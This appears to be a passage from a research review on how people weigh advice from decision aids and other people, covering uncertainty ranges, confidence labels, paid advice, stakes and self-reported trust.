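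People who produce ranges make a similar trade. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people to answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 95% sure contained the right answer. The ranges contained it 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical respondent would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States, widened that much, would run from below zero to 740 million. Two other groups, who were not told to be 95% sure, gave ranges about as wide for the same questions.

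Respondents' errors still tended to be larger when they gave wider ranges, with an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.82 in the three groups. The typical error was between 0.7 and 1.1 times the width of the range. So a listener is right to treat a narrow range from a person as a sign of a small error, but wrong to believe it has a 95% chance of containing the truth. Treating a narrow range from software as a sign of a small error is safe only if the designers let the width vary with the expected error.

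### Confidence or honesty

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe two rival predictions about how people respond to uncertainty in advice. The first is that precise advice persuades because people assume a confident adviser knows more. They cite research in which people preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates, and preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they couldn't easily check accuracy. The second prediction is that an adviser who admits uncertainty is more believable, because everyone knows the future is uncertain. In a 2016 study they cite, people trusted climate projections more when scientists included a 90% range.

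Both predictions could be true because they concern different comparisons. An adviser who says only "620" leaves the listener to guess how far off the number might be. Adding a range shows that the adviser has considered the uncertainty. Narrowing an existing range changes how much uncertainty the adviser admits, so we can't infer its effect from an experiment that only adds a range.

### Adding a range to a single number

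Gaertig and Simmons mostly tested the effect of adding a range to a best guess. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants, all in the United States, who earned bonuses for accurate predictions. In ten studies, participants predicted scores or hits in upcoming basketball, baseball or American football games. In the other two, they predicted deaths from COVID-19 or how 100 survey respondents had answered questions about themselves. After making their own predictions, participants saw a best guess from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. Half, or two thirds in the last study, also saw a range around it.

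In nine of the studies, participants chose for each question whether to submit their own number or the adviser's. In another, they made one choice for all questions. In the remaining two, they could revise their own numbers, so the researchers calculated the weight of advice. The table gives five of the results.

| Study | Task | How often people chose a best guess alone | How often they chose it with a range |
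| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Points in basketball games | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | Hits in baseball games | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| 6 | Hits in baseball games, random advice | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| 9 | Points in football games | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| 12 | Survey answers, 75% range | 34.8% | 40.6% |

People followed the advice more when it came with a range in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The difference was about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. The two weights of advice, which measure how far people moved their estimates toward the advice, rose from 0.30 to 0.32 and from 0.48 to 0.52. The exception was Study 4, where people followed the advice 1 percentage point less often when it included a range, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants in that study had no information about how many hits to expect in a game, and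 many made wild guesses, which may explain why they took the advice so often with or without a range.

Adding a range reliably made people more likely to choose the model's prediction, but the effect was small compared with the under-reliance in the same data. Where the researchers had designed the advice to be good, the model's predictions were closer to the outcomes than participants' own, yet people typically chose them only about a third of the time.

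Adding a range also made people more likely to follow bad advice. In Study 6, the human adviser's best guesses were random, and participants would have done better to ignore them. A range of nine hits either side, presented as a 90% range, still made people 4 points more likely to accept them. Study 7 compared good advice with random advice. Participants followed the good advice more, but the range had about the same effect on both. So a range seems to make advice more believable whether or not the advice is good.

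One reason may be that people check their own answer against the range and see a number that falls inside it as worth keeping. In Study 6, when a participant's prediction fell inside the adviser's range, seeing the range made no statistically significant difference to the rate of following the advice (26.2% without the range, 28.0% with it). When the prediction fell outside, the rate rose from 45.8% to 58.8%. In the COVID-19 study, seeing the range lowered the weight of advice from 0.43 to 0.37 for people whose prediction was inside it, and raised the weight from 0.49 to 0.56 for the rest.

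*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) found a similar overall effect when people saw graphs of a model's uncertainty. In the experiment, 190 participants estimated monthly rents for seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw the model's point prediction, and estimated again. One group saw only the prediction. Four other groups also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were, with the prediction marked at its mean. Their final estimates were on average $49 closer to the model's prediction than those of the group that saw only the prediction.

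This happened even when the curve had two humps with the prediction in the unlikely dip between them. A participant who understood the curve had good reason to move towards one of the humps instead. But the groups did not differ significantly in how far people moved from their first estimates, so the $49 is weaker evidence that the curves increased reliance than it first appears. The evidence also can't show whether anyone relied too much, since the seven hypothetical apartments had no real rents.

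### Narrowing the range

Study 12 by Gaertig and Simmons varied the width of the adviser's range and its stated probability together. Some participants saw 75% ranges, and others saw wider 95% ranges around the same best guesses. The first group chose the adviser's number 40.6% of the time and the second group 40.8%, and the researchers conclude that the width did not matter. In one example, the best guess was 56, with a 75% range of 50 to 62 and a 95% range of 46 to 66. If the errors follow a bell curve, both ranges imply a standard deviation of about 5 and so express the same precision, which means a well-informed reader should have treated them alike. The study doesn't show what would happen if an adviser offered 50 to 62 as a 95% range.

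The ranges in that study were also less reliable than the 95% label implied. The researchers set each best guess to be exactly right, 5 off or 11 off. Both kinds of range contained the truth in the first two cases and missed it in the third, so both had coverage of about 60%. Participants who saw the 95% label had no way to discover this.

McGrath and colleagues varied precision by showing one group a bell curve with a standard deviation of $80 and another group one with $250. Estimates were closest to the model's prediction in the $80 group, but the differences among all five groups fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was clearer among the 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning, who moved their estimates furthest when the curve was narrow. Only nine of them saw that curve, so this is weak evidence at best.

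The narrow curve understated the errors participants had already seen. The researchers drew the curves by hand, and in three practice cases they told participants that the model had missed by $84, $40 and $510. If the standard deviation were really $80, as the narrow curve showed, a miss of $510 would almost never happen. The curve with a standard deviation of $250 fitted the practice cases much better, yet people who saw the narrow curve gave final estimates closer to the model's.

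*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on width, because the range was the only advice participants received. In two experiments, 80 people each estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI system, and answered again. The researchers calculated the weight of advice from the midpoint of the range. In both experiments, people gave less weight to wider ranges. In the second, one group also saw separate labels for two kinds of uncertainty. Their average weight was 0.88 when both labels read "very low" and 0.18 when both read "very high". With both at "very high", more than half of the answers had a weight of 0, meaning the person kept the original estimate.

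People also moved less towards the midpoint when their own estimate was already inside the range, which agrees with the COVID-19 study. Width has a different effect here, because a very wide range contains almost any first estimate and so gives people little reason to move.

Participants in the first experiment were right to give wide ranges less weight, because the researchers had placed the midpoints of wider ranges further from the true price. But giving narrower ranges more weight would mislead people if a developer narrowed the ranges without improving the estimates. This is a worry for anyone using an aid whose calibration nobody has checked.

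### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

Holstein and colleagues also asked whether the source of the uncertainty matters. A model's estimate of a house price can be uncertain because prices vary for reasons that no available data can explain, or because the model was trained on too few similar houses. In the first experiment, the researchers described the uncertainty to each participant as one kind or the other. In the second, they gave one group an overall range and another group the same sort of range with a separate label for each kind of uncertainty.

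Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, describing the uncertainty as a gap in the AI system's knowledge seemed to make people slightly more sensitive to wide ranges, but this could have been chance. Labelling the two kinds separately hardly changed the average weight of advice (0.45, compared with 0.48 without separate labels). With about 40 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference.

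In principle, the two kinds of uncertainty deserve different responses. Suppose next week's sales at a shop will vary unpredictably with a standard deviation of 50 units. This variation adds the same error to the manager's forecast and the program's, so it doesn't affect how much weight she should give each. If the rest of her error has a standard deviation of 40 units and the rest of the program's has one of 20, and the two are independent, she should give the program a weight of 0.8. This holds even though the program's total error has a standard deviation of about 54 units, which would produce a wide range.

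If sales instead have no random variation and the program's whole error spread of 54 comes from a poor model, the range is just as wide, but the best weight on the program falls to 0.36. A manager who knows only the width can't tell which of these weights to use. Labeling the source of the uncertainty could therefore help, provided that users understand the label. In the first house-price experiment, the midpoints were equally far off whichever label people saw, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it.

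### When a confidence label is wrong

Some aids label a suggestion with a confidence level instead of giving a range. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested such labels with 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The AI system was a script that suggested the right answer for half the puzzles. In a pilot study, unaided people had got about 26% right.

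On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the suggestion's accuracy, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five, they showed medium confidence. Seeing the suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

People tended to follow the confidence label, whether it was high or low. They more often gave up a correct first answer for a wrong suggestion when the label showed high confidence. When a correct suggestion had a low-confidence label, people whose first answer was wrong usually failed to correct it. Understating confidence therefore also did considerable harm, because it led people to reject good advice.

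Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence label didn't match whether the suggestion was correct. But people who simply trusted the labels would have produced the same pattern, because reversed labels always marked wrong suggestions as high confidence and right ones as low confidence. The puzzles also came in a fixed order with fixed labels, so some of the difference may be due to some puzzles being harder than others.

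Fregosi and colleagues also use "calibrated" in an unusual way. An aid that is right 90% of the time when it reports high confidence may be perfectly calibrated, but one in ten of those suggestions will still be wrong. They would count each of those wrong suggestions as miscalibrated. Their experiment shows how much harm a confident mistake can do. Better calibration would make such mistakes rarer but would not eliminate them.

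### Judging a forecast by its bounds

People judge narrow and wide ranges very differently once they know the outcome. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) had 250 people read about two geologists who each predicted that lava from a volcano would most likely flow 30 km. Geologist A gave a range of 25 to 35 km and Geologist B gave one of 5 to 55 km. Some participants saw only the ranges, without the 30 km estimate, but this made no difference to their judgements. Before learning the outcome, 88% of participants thought A conveyed more certainty and 87% thought A used the more advanced models.

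Participants then learned how far the lava had flowed and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct).

| Actual flow | Rating of A (25 to 35 km) | Rating of B (5 to 55 km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 km | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 55 km | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 65 km | 2.3 | 4.1 |

Both geologists had the same central estimate, so their errors were identical, but participants rated B's forecast as much more correct. They rated B no lower for a flow at the edge of the range than for one 10 km inside it. They seem to have judged the forecasts mainly by whether the outcome fell within the range, because if they had used normalised error, they would have rated B lower at the edge.

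They did this even when the stated probabilities explained the difference in width. In a second experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts describe almost the same bell curve. When the water reached 8 km, the narrow forecast got an average rating of 3.9 and the wide one 5.9, even though a well-calibrated 50% range should miss half the time.

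People were asked different questions in the two cases, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the United Nations one. The United Nations question asked which estimate was better, and people preferred a narrow range that missed the true value to a wide one that was almost useless. Readers of the geologists' forecasts judged how correct each forecast was, which puts less emphasis on usefulness.

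Users of a decision aid see the width of a range when they decide whether to follow it, but they may learn the outcome much later or never. A developer whose users rarely learn the outcome has a reason to make the ranges too narrow. If users do see outcomes, ranges that often miss the true value will look bad, so the developer has a reason to make them too wide.

### A careful user with a falsely precise aid

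Suppose the counting program presents 590 to 650 as an 80% range, although its error spread is still 60. The range extends only 30 either side of the estimate, or half the error spread, so ranges like it will contain the true count about 38% of the time. The crowd counter believes the 80% label and calculates from it that the program's error spread is 23.

Her own error spread is 100. Assuming independent errors, she uses the formula for the best weight and gives the program 10,000 / 10,548, or about 0.95, when she should have given it 0.735. Her final error spread rises from about 51 to about 57. By the accuracy standard she has over-relied, even though she used the right formula and every fact she had, because the label overstated the program's precision.

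The program's false precision distorts her confidence much more than her estimate. She believes her final error spread is 23, so her 80% ranges will contain the truth only about 39% of the time. Anyone who uses her answer will inherit this false precision, which will seem to have been confirmed by a person who looked at the photograph.

The cost to her estimate stays small because the program really is more accurate than she is. With the same label on a worse program, the cost grows quickly:

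| Program's actual error spread | Coverage of its "80%" ranges | Best weight | Final error spread at best weight | Final error spread at 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | 80% | 0.95 | 23 | 23 |
| 60 | 38% | 0.735 | 51 | 57 |
| 100 | 24% | 0.5 | 71 | 95 |
| 150 | 16% | 0.31 | 83 | 142 |

In the last row, she would have done better to ignore the program, since her error spread without it is 100.

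Most people are less willing to follow advice than this careful user. A falsely narrow range could help someone who would otherwise give the program a weight of only 0.37. If it raised her weight to 0.6, her final error spread would fall from 67 to 54. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI system appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. But a falsely narrow range would also raise reliance on a bad program, and it misleads users about how far off their answers might be.

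False precision can also lead people to follow advice more often because their own estimates are more likely to fall outside a narrow range. If the program gave ranges that reflected its actual uncertainty, the crowd counter's first estimate would fall inside them about 49% of the time, compared with about 20% for ranges as narrow as 590 to 650. Participants in the sports and house-price experiments were more inclined to follow the advice when their first estimates fell outside the range.

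She can't easily detect the false label by comparing her estimates with the program's. Most of the disagreement comes from her own errors, so the typical gap is 117, not much larger than the 103 it would be if the label were right. She could detect the false label much faster with true counts. Over 20 photographs, correctly labeled 80% ranges should contain the true count about 16 times, and these would contain it about eight times. But someone would first have to count the people in all 20 photographs by hand.

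## How the cost of advice affects whether it is followed

Someone using a decision aid to estimate the number of people in each of 20 photographs would need hours to check its suggestions by hand. Besides this effort, she may have to pay for the suggestions, spend time getting them, and face a penalty if her final answers are wrong. A rational user would respond differently to each of these four burdens.

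| Cost | What it should affect | What it should do to the weight on the suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the suggestion | Whether to buy it | Nothing, once she has paid |
| Time or effort of getting it | Whether to consult the aid | Nothing, once she has the suggestion |
| Effort of checking it | How closely to check | If she doesn't check, the weight should fit the aid's usual accuracy |
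| Penalty for a wrong answer | How much to spend on advice and checking | Nothing directly |

### What a suggestion is worth

Suppose the crowd counter loses $0.001 times the square of her error, so a miss of 100 people costs her $10. If her estimates are unbiased, her average loss is $0.001 times her error variance. The spread of her own errors is 100 and the spread of the program's is 60. The table applies when their errors are independent.

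| What she does | Average loss per photograph |
| --- | --- |
| Uses only her own estimate | $10.00 |
| Gives the program a weight of 0.37 | $4.46 |
| Adopts the program's number | $3.60 |
| Gives the program the best weight, 0.735 | $2.65 |

The program's advice is therefore worth up to $7.35 per photograph to her. If it costs more than that, she should count alone. Once she has the advice, the best weight to give it is 0.735 whether she paid $7 or nothing, because that weight depends only on the two error spreads.

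How much she should pay also depends on how well she will use the advice. At $6, compared with not buying, she ends up $1.35 better off if she gives the program the best weight, but 46 cents worse off if she gives it a weight of only 0.37.

She can use the same figures to decide how much effort to put in herself. Her own estimate reduces the loss from $3.60 to $2.65, so it is worth 95 cents. If she values the time and trouble of looking closely at a photograph at more than that, she should adopt the program's number. A perfect count by hand would remove the $2.65 that remains after her estimate, so it is worth doing only if she values the extra effort at less than that. When the two sets of errors correlate at 0.5, her estimate saves only about 5 cents, and adopting the program's number is sensible unless looking takes almost no effort. Adopting it still counts as over-reliance by the accuracy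 standard, which ignores effort.

A penalty ten times as large would multiply every figure in the table by ten. The crowd counter should then pay up to $73.50 for the advice and be much more willing to count by hand, but the best weight on the program would stay at 0.735 unless the higher stakes made her work harder. If extra care reduced her own error spread to 60, that weight would fall to 0.5.

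### Advice that people have paid for

*Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) describes the best-known test of whether people follow paid advice more than free advice of the same quality. The advice came from other people, not a machine. In the first of three experiments, 73 students estimated the years of 15 events in American history, such as the founding of NATO. They then answered the same questions again, this time with the option to see advice, and repeated the process with 15 other events. The advice was free for one set of questions and cost $4 for the other.

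Each piece of advice was an estimate that Gino had picked at random from the answers of 50 people in an earlier session. Participants knew this, and the advice for each question was the same whether it was free or paid. Of the participants, 95% accepted the free advice and 56% bought the paid advice. On average, they gave free advice a weight of 0.46 and paid advice a weight of 0.72.

People who buy advice may differ from those who merely accept it, for example by being less sure of their own answers. If so, they would follow advice more closely at any price. Gino found that buyers' first ranges were not significantly wider than those of other participants, which suggests that buyers were about as confident. She also found that the same buyers gave free advice a weight of about 0.41 and paid advice a weight of more than 0.7.

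That comparison is more convincing, but the reported degrees of freedom imply that its significance test used only about ten of the 41 buyers, probably because the method drops anyone with a missing weight on any question. A separate analysis that kept all the usable answers and accounted for the width of people's first ranges estimated the effect of paying at 0.25.

The advice was also a bad deal at $4. Participants earned 40 cents for each estimate within ten years of the true date, so the advice had to bring ten more of their 15 estimates within that range to pay for itself. Advisers who knew no more than the participants were very unlikely to achieve that. Participants who bought the advice either expected far too much of it or didn't work out how many estimates it had to improve.

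In the second experiment, the 88 participants had no choice about buying advice. They all received it on both sets of questions and paid $4 for one set. They gave the free advice an average weight of 0.42 and the paid advice 0.62. Since everyone paid the same total, the label "paid" contained no information that should have affected their answers.

In the third experiment, 168 people could ask for advice on ten questions, knowing that a coin toss would decide whether they paid for it. The price was $1 for half of them and $2 for the rest. Only 80 asked for the advice.

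| Price if the coin came up heads | Weight when the advice turned out free | Weight when they had to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 0.38 (21 people) | 0.51 (23 people) |
| $2 | 0.47 (13 people) | 0.65 (23 people) |

Everyone in the table had wanted the advice, and who paid for it was random, so differences between people who choose to buy advice and people who don't can't explain the gap within each row. This is the best of the three designs, though the groups are small.

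Gino attributes the effect to the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting money that one can't get back influence a later decision. Someone who has paid for advice may use it so that the money doesn't feel wasted. If so, paying $2 should have a bigger effect than paying $1. The gap was larger at $2 (0.18 compared with 0.13), but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant. Even when they got the advice free, people who had risked $2 gave it somewhat more weight than those who had risked $1. A sunk cost can't explain that, because they had spent nothing. Fewer people asked for advice at the higher price, and those who did may have valued it more from the start.

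Another explanation is that people take a higher price as a sign of better advice. Outside the laboratory, better advice often costs more, so a buyer who knows little about an adviser can reasonably give more weight to an expensive one. Gino tried to rule this out by telling participants where the advice came from. In the third experiment, she also had them rate the accuracy of each piece of advice. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much weight participants gave the advice, and she took this as evidence that perceived quality was not the cause. But people normally move further towards advice they think is accurate, so the ratings may have been a poor measure of what participants believed.

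Taken at face value, the results show over-reliance on paid advice. When two people are equally knowledgeable and make independent errors, the best weight to give the other's estimate is 0.5. The weight of 0.46 in the first experiment was therefore about right for free advice, and 0.72 was too high for paid advice. But the loss of accuracy is modest. A person who always used 0.72 would have an error spread about 9% larger than one who always used 0.5.

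### How far to trust the 2008 result

Another reason for caution is that a Harvard Business School investigation concluded in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct in studies from four later papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She has denied the allegations, and the findings don't establish anything about the 2008 data.

Many Co-Authors is a website that collects information about where the data in Gino's papers came from. Her co-authors on joint papers are asked whether she was involved in collecting the data for each study. She was the only author of the 2008 paper, so there is no co-author to ask. The site's page on it, *Living #136*, has only a note that the authors have not written anything about the paper, which is not evidence for or against the results.

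No independent group seems to have published a replication, so the size of the effect rests on one author's three experiments. Gino cites two earlier studies by other researchers with similar results. In one, from 2004, people estimated the prices of backpacks and could share their potential winnings with an adviser. Those who committed the money in advance used the advice more and were more accurate. In the other, from 2006, paying in advance also increased the use of advice. However, the advisers in both studies were experts, so participants may have taken the payment as a sign that the advice was good.

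Olivola (2018) found sunk-cost effects in eight experiments with 6,076 participants, even when someone other than the decision-maker had borne the cost. The experiments covered a range of scenarios, not numerical advice, but they make it plausible that an employee would feel some pressure to use an expensive program her employer had bought.

### Advisers who are paid a lot

In other circumstances, more money makes people less willing to follow advice. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) had 1,503 online participants guess ten coin tosses and solve ten visual puzzles from an intelligence test. Participants then learned their own scores and could keep their answers or swap them for those of an earlier participant who had scored 7 out of 10 on the coin tosses or 9 out of 10 on the puzzles. The researchers would check one submitted answer from each of ten randomly chosen participants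 and pay a bonus if it was correct.

Both scores were on the screen, so anyone who scored lower than the adviser should have swapped their answers for the adviser's. About 25% of the time, these participants kept their own worse answers. Participants who had beaten the adviser accepted the adviser's worse answers in only 2 of 73 cases.

Some participants read that the adviser had received a $0.50 bonus, and others read that the bonus was $100. The large bonus made people 5.5 to 6 percentage points less likely to accept good advice, an effect that was only just statistically significant. In a third group, the adviser earned an extra 25 cents for each person who used the answers, and this made no significant difference.

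This doesn't contradict Gino's finding, because Ronayne and Sgroi's participants didn't pay the $100 and so had no money to feel they had wasted. The bonus couldn't signal quality either, because they already knew the adviser's score and that the adviser had not known about the $100 beforehand. Ronayne and Sgroi suggest that the explanation is envy, which they measured with a questionnaire. More envious people were more likely to take the advice when the bonus was small, perhaps because they wanted to catch up, but not when it was large. Since people are unlikely to envy a program, the result probably applies more to human consultants than to decision aids. Participants also had to choose between two sets of answers, so they couldn't compromise as people can with a number.

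Another of Ronayne and Sgroi's measures, a questionnaire about the sunk-cost fallacy, may matter more for software. Participants who scored higher on it were less likely to take good advice. Their model predicts that the least susceptible people would accept good advice 79% of the time on the coin tosses and 84% on the puzzles, compared with 58% and 68% for the most susceptible. They attribute this to people not wanting to waste the effort they had put into their own answers. Sunk costs could therefore make people follow advice they have paid for, but also stick to estimates they have worked on. In a typical experiment, people make a first estimate and then get free advice, so only the second effect could apply, which might contribute to the low weight they give advice.

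### Waiting for a suggestion

Even free suggestions can take time to get. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants had to type a code to see the suggestion, which often kept them from seeing it.

The conference abstract *Is it auto or manual?* describes two experiments on the cost of waiting. Participants judged the motion of dots on a screen and could use recommendations from an algorithm described to them as 70% accurate. They were correct on about 95% of easy trials and about 55% of hard ones.

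If the algorithm's errors are independent of hers, a participant who is 95% sure of her answer should keep it even if the algorithm disagrees. Since the recommendation wouldn't change her answer, she shouldn't wait for it. On a hard trial, following the algorithm raises her accuracy from 55% to 70%, which may well be worth a short wait.

In the first experiment, participants chose whether to ask for a recommendation. When the algorithm was right 80% of the time instead of 70%, they asked more often on the easy trials, where its advice was of little use to them at either accuracy. The extra requests might have been wasted effort, though a participant who was unsure on a particular easy trial could still have benefited.

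In the second experiment, the recommendation appeared automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter wait, people looked at it more often but also disagreed with it more often. People who have waited longer may feel more committed to the advice, as they might if they had paid for it. A simpler explanation is that a longer wait changes who sees the recommendation. After 2.8 seconds, the people still waiting would mostly be those with no answer of their own, who have little reason to disagree. With a shorter wait, people who have already made up their minds would see it too. The same selection problem arises when people choose to buy advice, and the abstract doesn't give enough detail to distinguish between the explanations.

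The response times suggested at least two kinds of user. Some quickly agreed with the recommendation, treating it as a better-than-chance guess, while others took longer and tried to combine it with what they had seen. On hard trials, quick agreement is a reasonable way to save effort, because a person who is right 55% of the time has little to add.

### Paying more for advice than it saves

*Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice* (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of an automated adviser that people could pay for. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran the trial online in 2020 with 3,423 adults. Each worked through nine problems about dividing a sum of money among several debts to keep interest and late fees as low as possible. In one, they had £1,000 to put towards loans with annual interest rates of 22.5%, 45.9% and 49.5%. The best solution was to pay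 off the most expensive loan first and put the rest towards the next most expensive.

Participants solved the first three problems alone. In the next three, some could use the automated adviser for free, some could offer to pay for it, and a control group had no help. The adviser filled in the best allocation, which participants could accept or change. They knew this allocation was the best, so overriding it could never save money. Even so, people with free access declined the adviser in about a quarter of the problems. Those who received its recommendation, whether free or paid for, overrode it about 5% of the time.

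The researchers measured how much people valued the tool by asking them to state the most they would pay for it and then drawing a random price. Anyone whose offer was above the price bought the tool at that price, and everyone else paid nothing and went without. Under this method, people do best by stating their true value, because overstating it risks paying more than the tool is worth to them and understating it risks missing a chance to buy it for less.

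People who wanted the paid tool offered to pay an average of 35% of the maximum possible savings on the problem. Yet participants lost only about 22% of the possible savings in the first three problems, which they solved without help. Many were therefore willing to pay more than the tool would save them. Chak and colleagues suggest that they may have underestimated their own performance or valued being spared the calculation. In a survey afterwards, about 71% of participants said they liked the tool because it was quick and easy, and 30% because they didn't have to think about how to solve the problems.

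The small stakes make the second explanation quite plausible. Participants earned 10p for every £8 they saved. In the £1,000 problem, the best and worst solutions differed by about £17, which was worth 21p to participants. If fees counted against the savings, as they presumably did, the average offer would have been worth about 7p and the average unaided loss about 5p. Paying an extra 2p or 3p to avoid doing the calculation is hardly irrational. Participants also made their offers by moving a slider, and the offers were spread almost evenly between nothing and the maximum, so some people may not have thought hard about the amount. The trial doesn't show whether people would overpay for help with real debts.

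On the first problem they worked on with the tool, people who had paid for it were about 4 percentage points more likely to override its recommendation than people who got it free, after the researchers allowed for differences in financial literacy, trust in algorithms and other characteristics. This result, from an automated aid, is the opposite of Gino's finding that people follow advice more closely when they have paid for it.

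However, the two groups weren't comparable. To get the paid tool, a participant had to want it and offer more than a random price, so people who offered more were more likely to get it. Someone who pushed the slider to the top without much thought would often get the tool, and might then be just as careless with the allocation. Gino tossed a coin to decide who paid in her third experiment, but Chak and colleagues did not, so we can't tell from their result whether payment itself reduces overrides.

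### When mistakes cost more

People should take more care over whether to accept a suggestion when a mistake costs them more. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this with online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, workers gave an answer, saw an AI system's prediction and answered again. One group expected fixed pay, while the other would lose part of a possible bonus for each mistake: 80 cents out of $2 on half of the reviews, and 10 cents out of $1 on the rest.

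To assess reliance, the researchers measured how often people corrected a wrong answer when the AI system was right and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Among the 85 people in the first experiment, those who stood to lose 80 cents made more of these corrections than people on fixed pay and were about as good at resisting wrong advice. People with only 10 cents at stake didn't make significantly more corrections than those on fixed pay and were worse at resisting wrong advice.

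Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure to perform improves reliance, but the effects were tiny. On a scale where 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means complete separation, both statistically significant differences were about 0.02. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, no better than tossing a coin. People changed their answers more often with the bonus (16.3% vs. 11.6% of the time), which suggests that pressure may have made them more willing to switch rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

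The task left little room for improvement, because the researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI system would be wrong on half of them. Following all of its advice would have worked no better than guessing. Workers could also check the predictions only against the text, which most evidently couldn't judge. Higher stakes should make people check more, but this helps only if they can find the mistakes.

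A second experiment, with 76 people, highlighted the words that had influenced the AI system's prediction. The benefit of high stakes was no longer statistically significant. People who stood to lose 10 cents were again worse than those on fixed pay at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith think the highlighting made the system too persuasive, even though it sometimes marked ordinary words such as "is".

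## What people say about their reliance and what they do

Haduong and Smith recorded each worker's answer before and after the AI system's prediction, so they could see who had switched. An organisation that uses a decision aid may have no such record, and it is much easier to ask people how much they rely on the aid.

Before the crowd counter starts on her photographs, her manager could ask how closely she expects to follow the counting program, or how much she trusts it. Afterwards, he could ask how much it affected her counts. Even honest answers could be misleading about how much she relies on the program, for reasons that depend on the question.

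### Expecting to follow an aid

Suppose she expects to give the program's counts about half the weight, but then adopts its count on half of the photographs and keeps her own on the rest. Her forecast would be right on average but wrong for every photograph. She also makes it before seeing any suggestions, so she can't know how many will match her own counts or look absurd. Her forecast probably better predicts whether she will open the program at all, because she bases that decision only on what she already believes.

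Asking an estimator how much she expects to rely on a program could change how much she relies on it. If she has told her manager that she relies on her own judgement, she may feel she has to show independence and so reject good suggestions. If she has said she will follow the program, she may feel awkward about overriding it. The question may also make her think harder about where the program goes wrong. Psychologists call this kind of change the question-behaviour effect. To measure it, researchers would have to ask only a random half of the participants what they expect, then compare the weight of advice in the two halves. If they ask everyone, a close match between expectations and behaviour could mean that people know themselves well or that they are keeping their word.

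In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) came close to recording how much weight people expected to give advice in a numerical task. In one experiment, 120 participants watched an array of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. Before seeing an algorithm's estimate, they divided 100% of the weight between their own answer and the algorithm's. The joint answer was the weighted average of the two.

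The stated weight determined the joint answer, so it had to match the actual weight. The design shows what people think of an algorithm in general, but it can't test how well they forecast their own reliance, because they couldn't change their minds once they saw the number. To test that directly, researchers could ask people what weight they expect to give an aid, leave them free to give it a different weight, and then measure the weight they gave.

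### Trusting an aid

A trust rating describes the aid, but how much someone should rely on the aid also depends on their own accuracy. Suppose two people both know that a program's error spread is 60, and their errors are independent of the program's. If one person's error spread is 100, they should give the program's estimate a weight of 0.735. If the other's is 30, they should give it a weight of only 0.2. Both could give the program the same trust rating and, if they weight its estimates correctly, still rely on it to very different degrees.

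Beliefs about an adviser can change behaviour. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, then saw another answer and could switch. When an AI system disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. Other participants, who were told that the same system's answers came from a person, switched 17% of the time. Each group had only about 50 people, but the difference is large. A questionnaire might not capture the belief responsible, though, and people who trust an aid less may not simply move less towards its suggestions. Goodwin and colleagues found that people who distrusted a forecasting system tended to narrow its ranges.

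In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 participants in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, in February and March 2024. Before planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it themselves and how confident they were in an AI system's help. They could then write a plan alone or request advice, which GPT-4 had generated beforehand and which was the same for everyone.

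Participants requested advice for 81% of the events. Their ratings of confidence in the AI and in themselves predicted these requests well. With the other rating held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about five. For a person with an even chance of requesting advice, that rise in confidence in the AI would increase the chance to 84%, while the rise in self-confidence would reduce it to 16%.

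The ratings were much worse at predicting what people did with the advice. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how similar the final plan was to the AI's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who had requested advice, similarity was 0.02 higher for each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI, and 0.03 lower for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny.

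Part of the gap may arise because participants chose whether to ask for advice. Many people with little confidence in the AI never asked, so those who did ask differed less in confidence, and their ratings could predict less about how much advice they used. Similarity is also a crude measure, because participants didn't write a first plan to compare with the final one. People who asked for the advice evidently used a lot of it, since more than half of the plans written with advice had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 5% of those written without it. But how much they used had little to do with how confident they had said they were.

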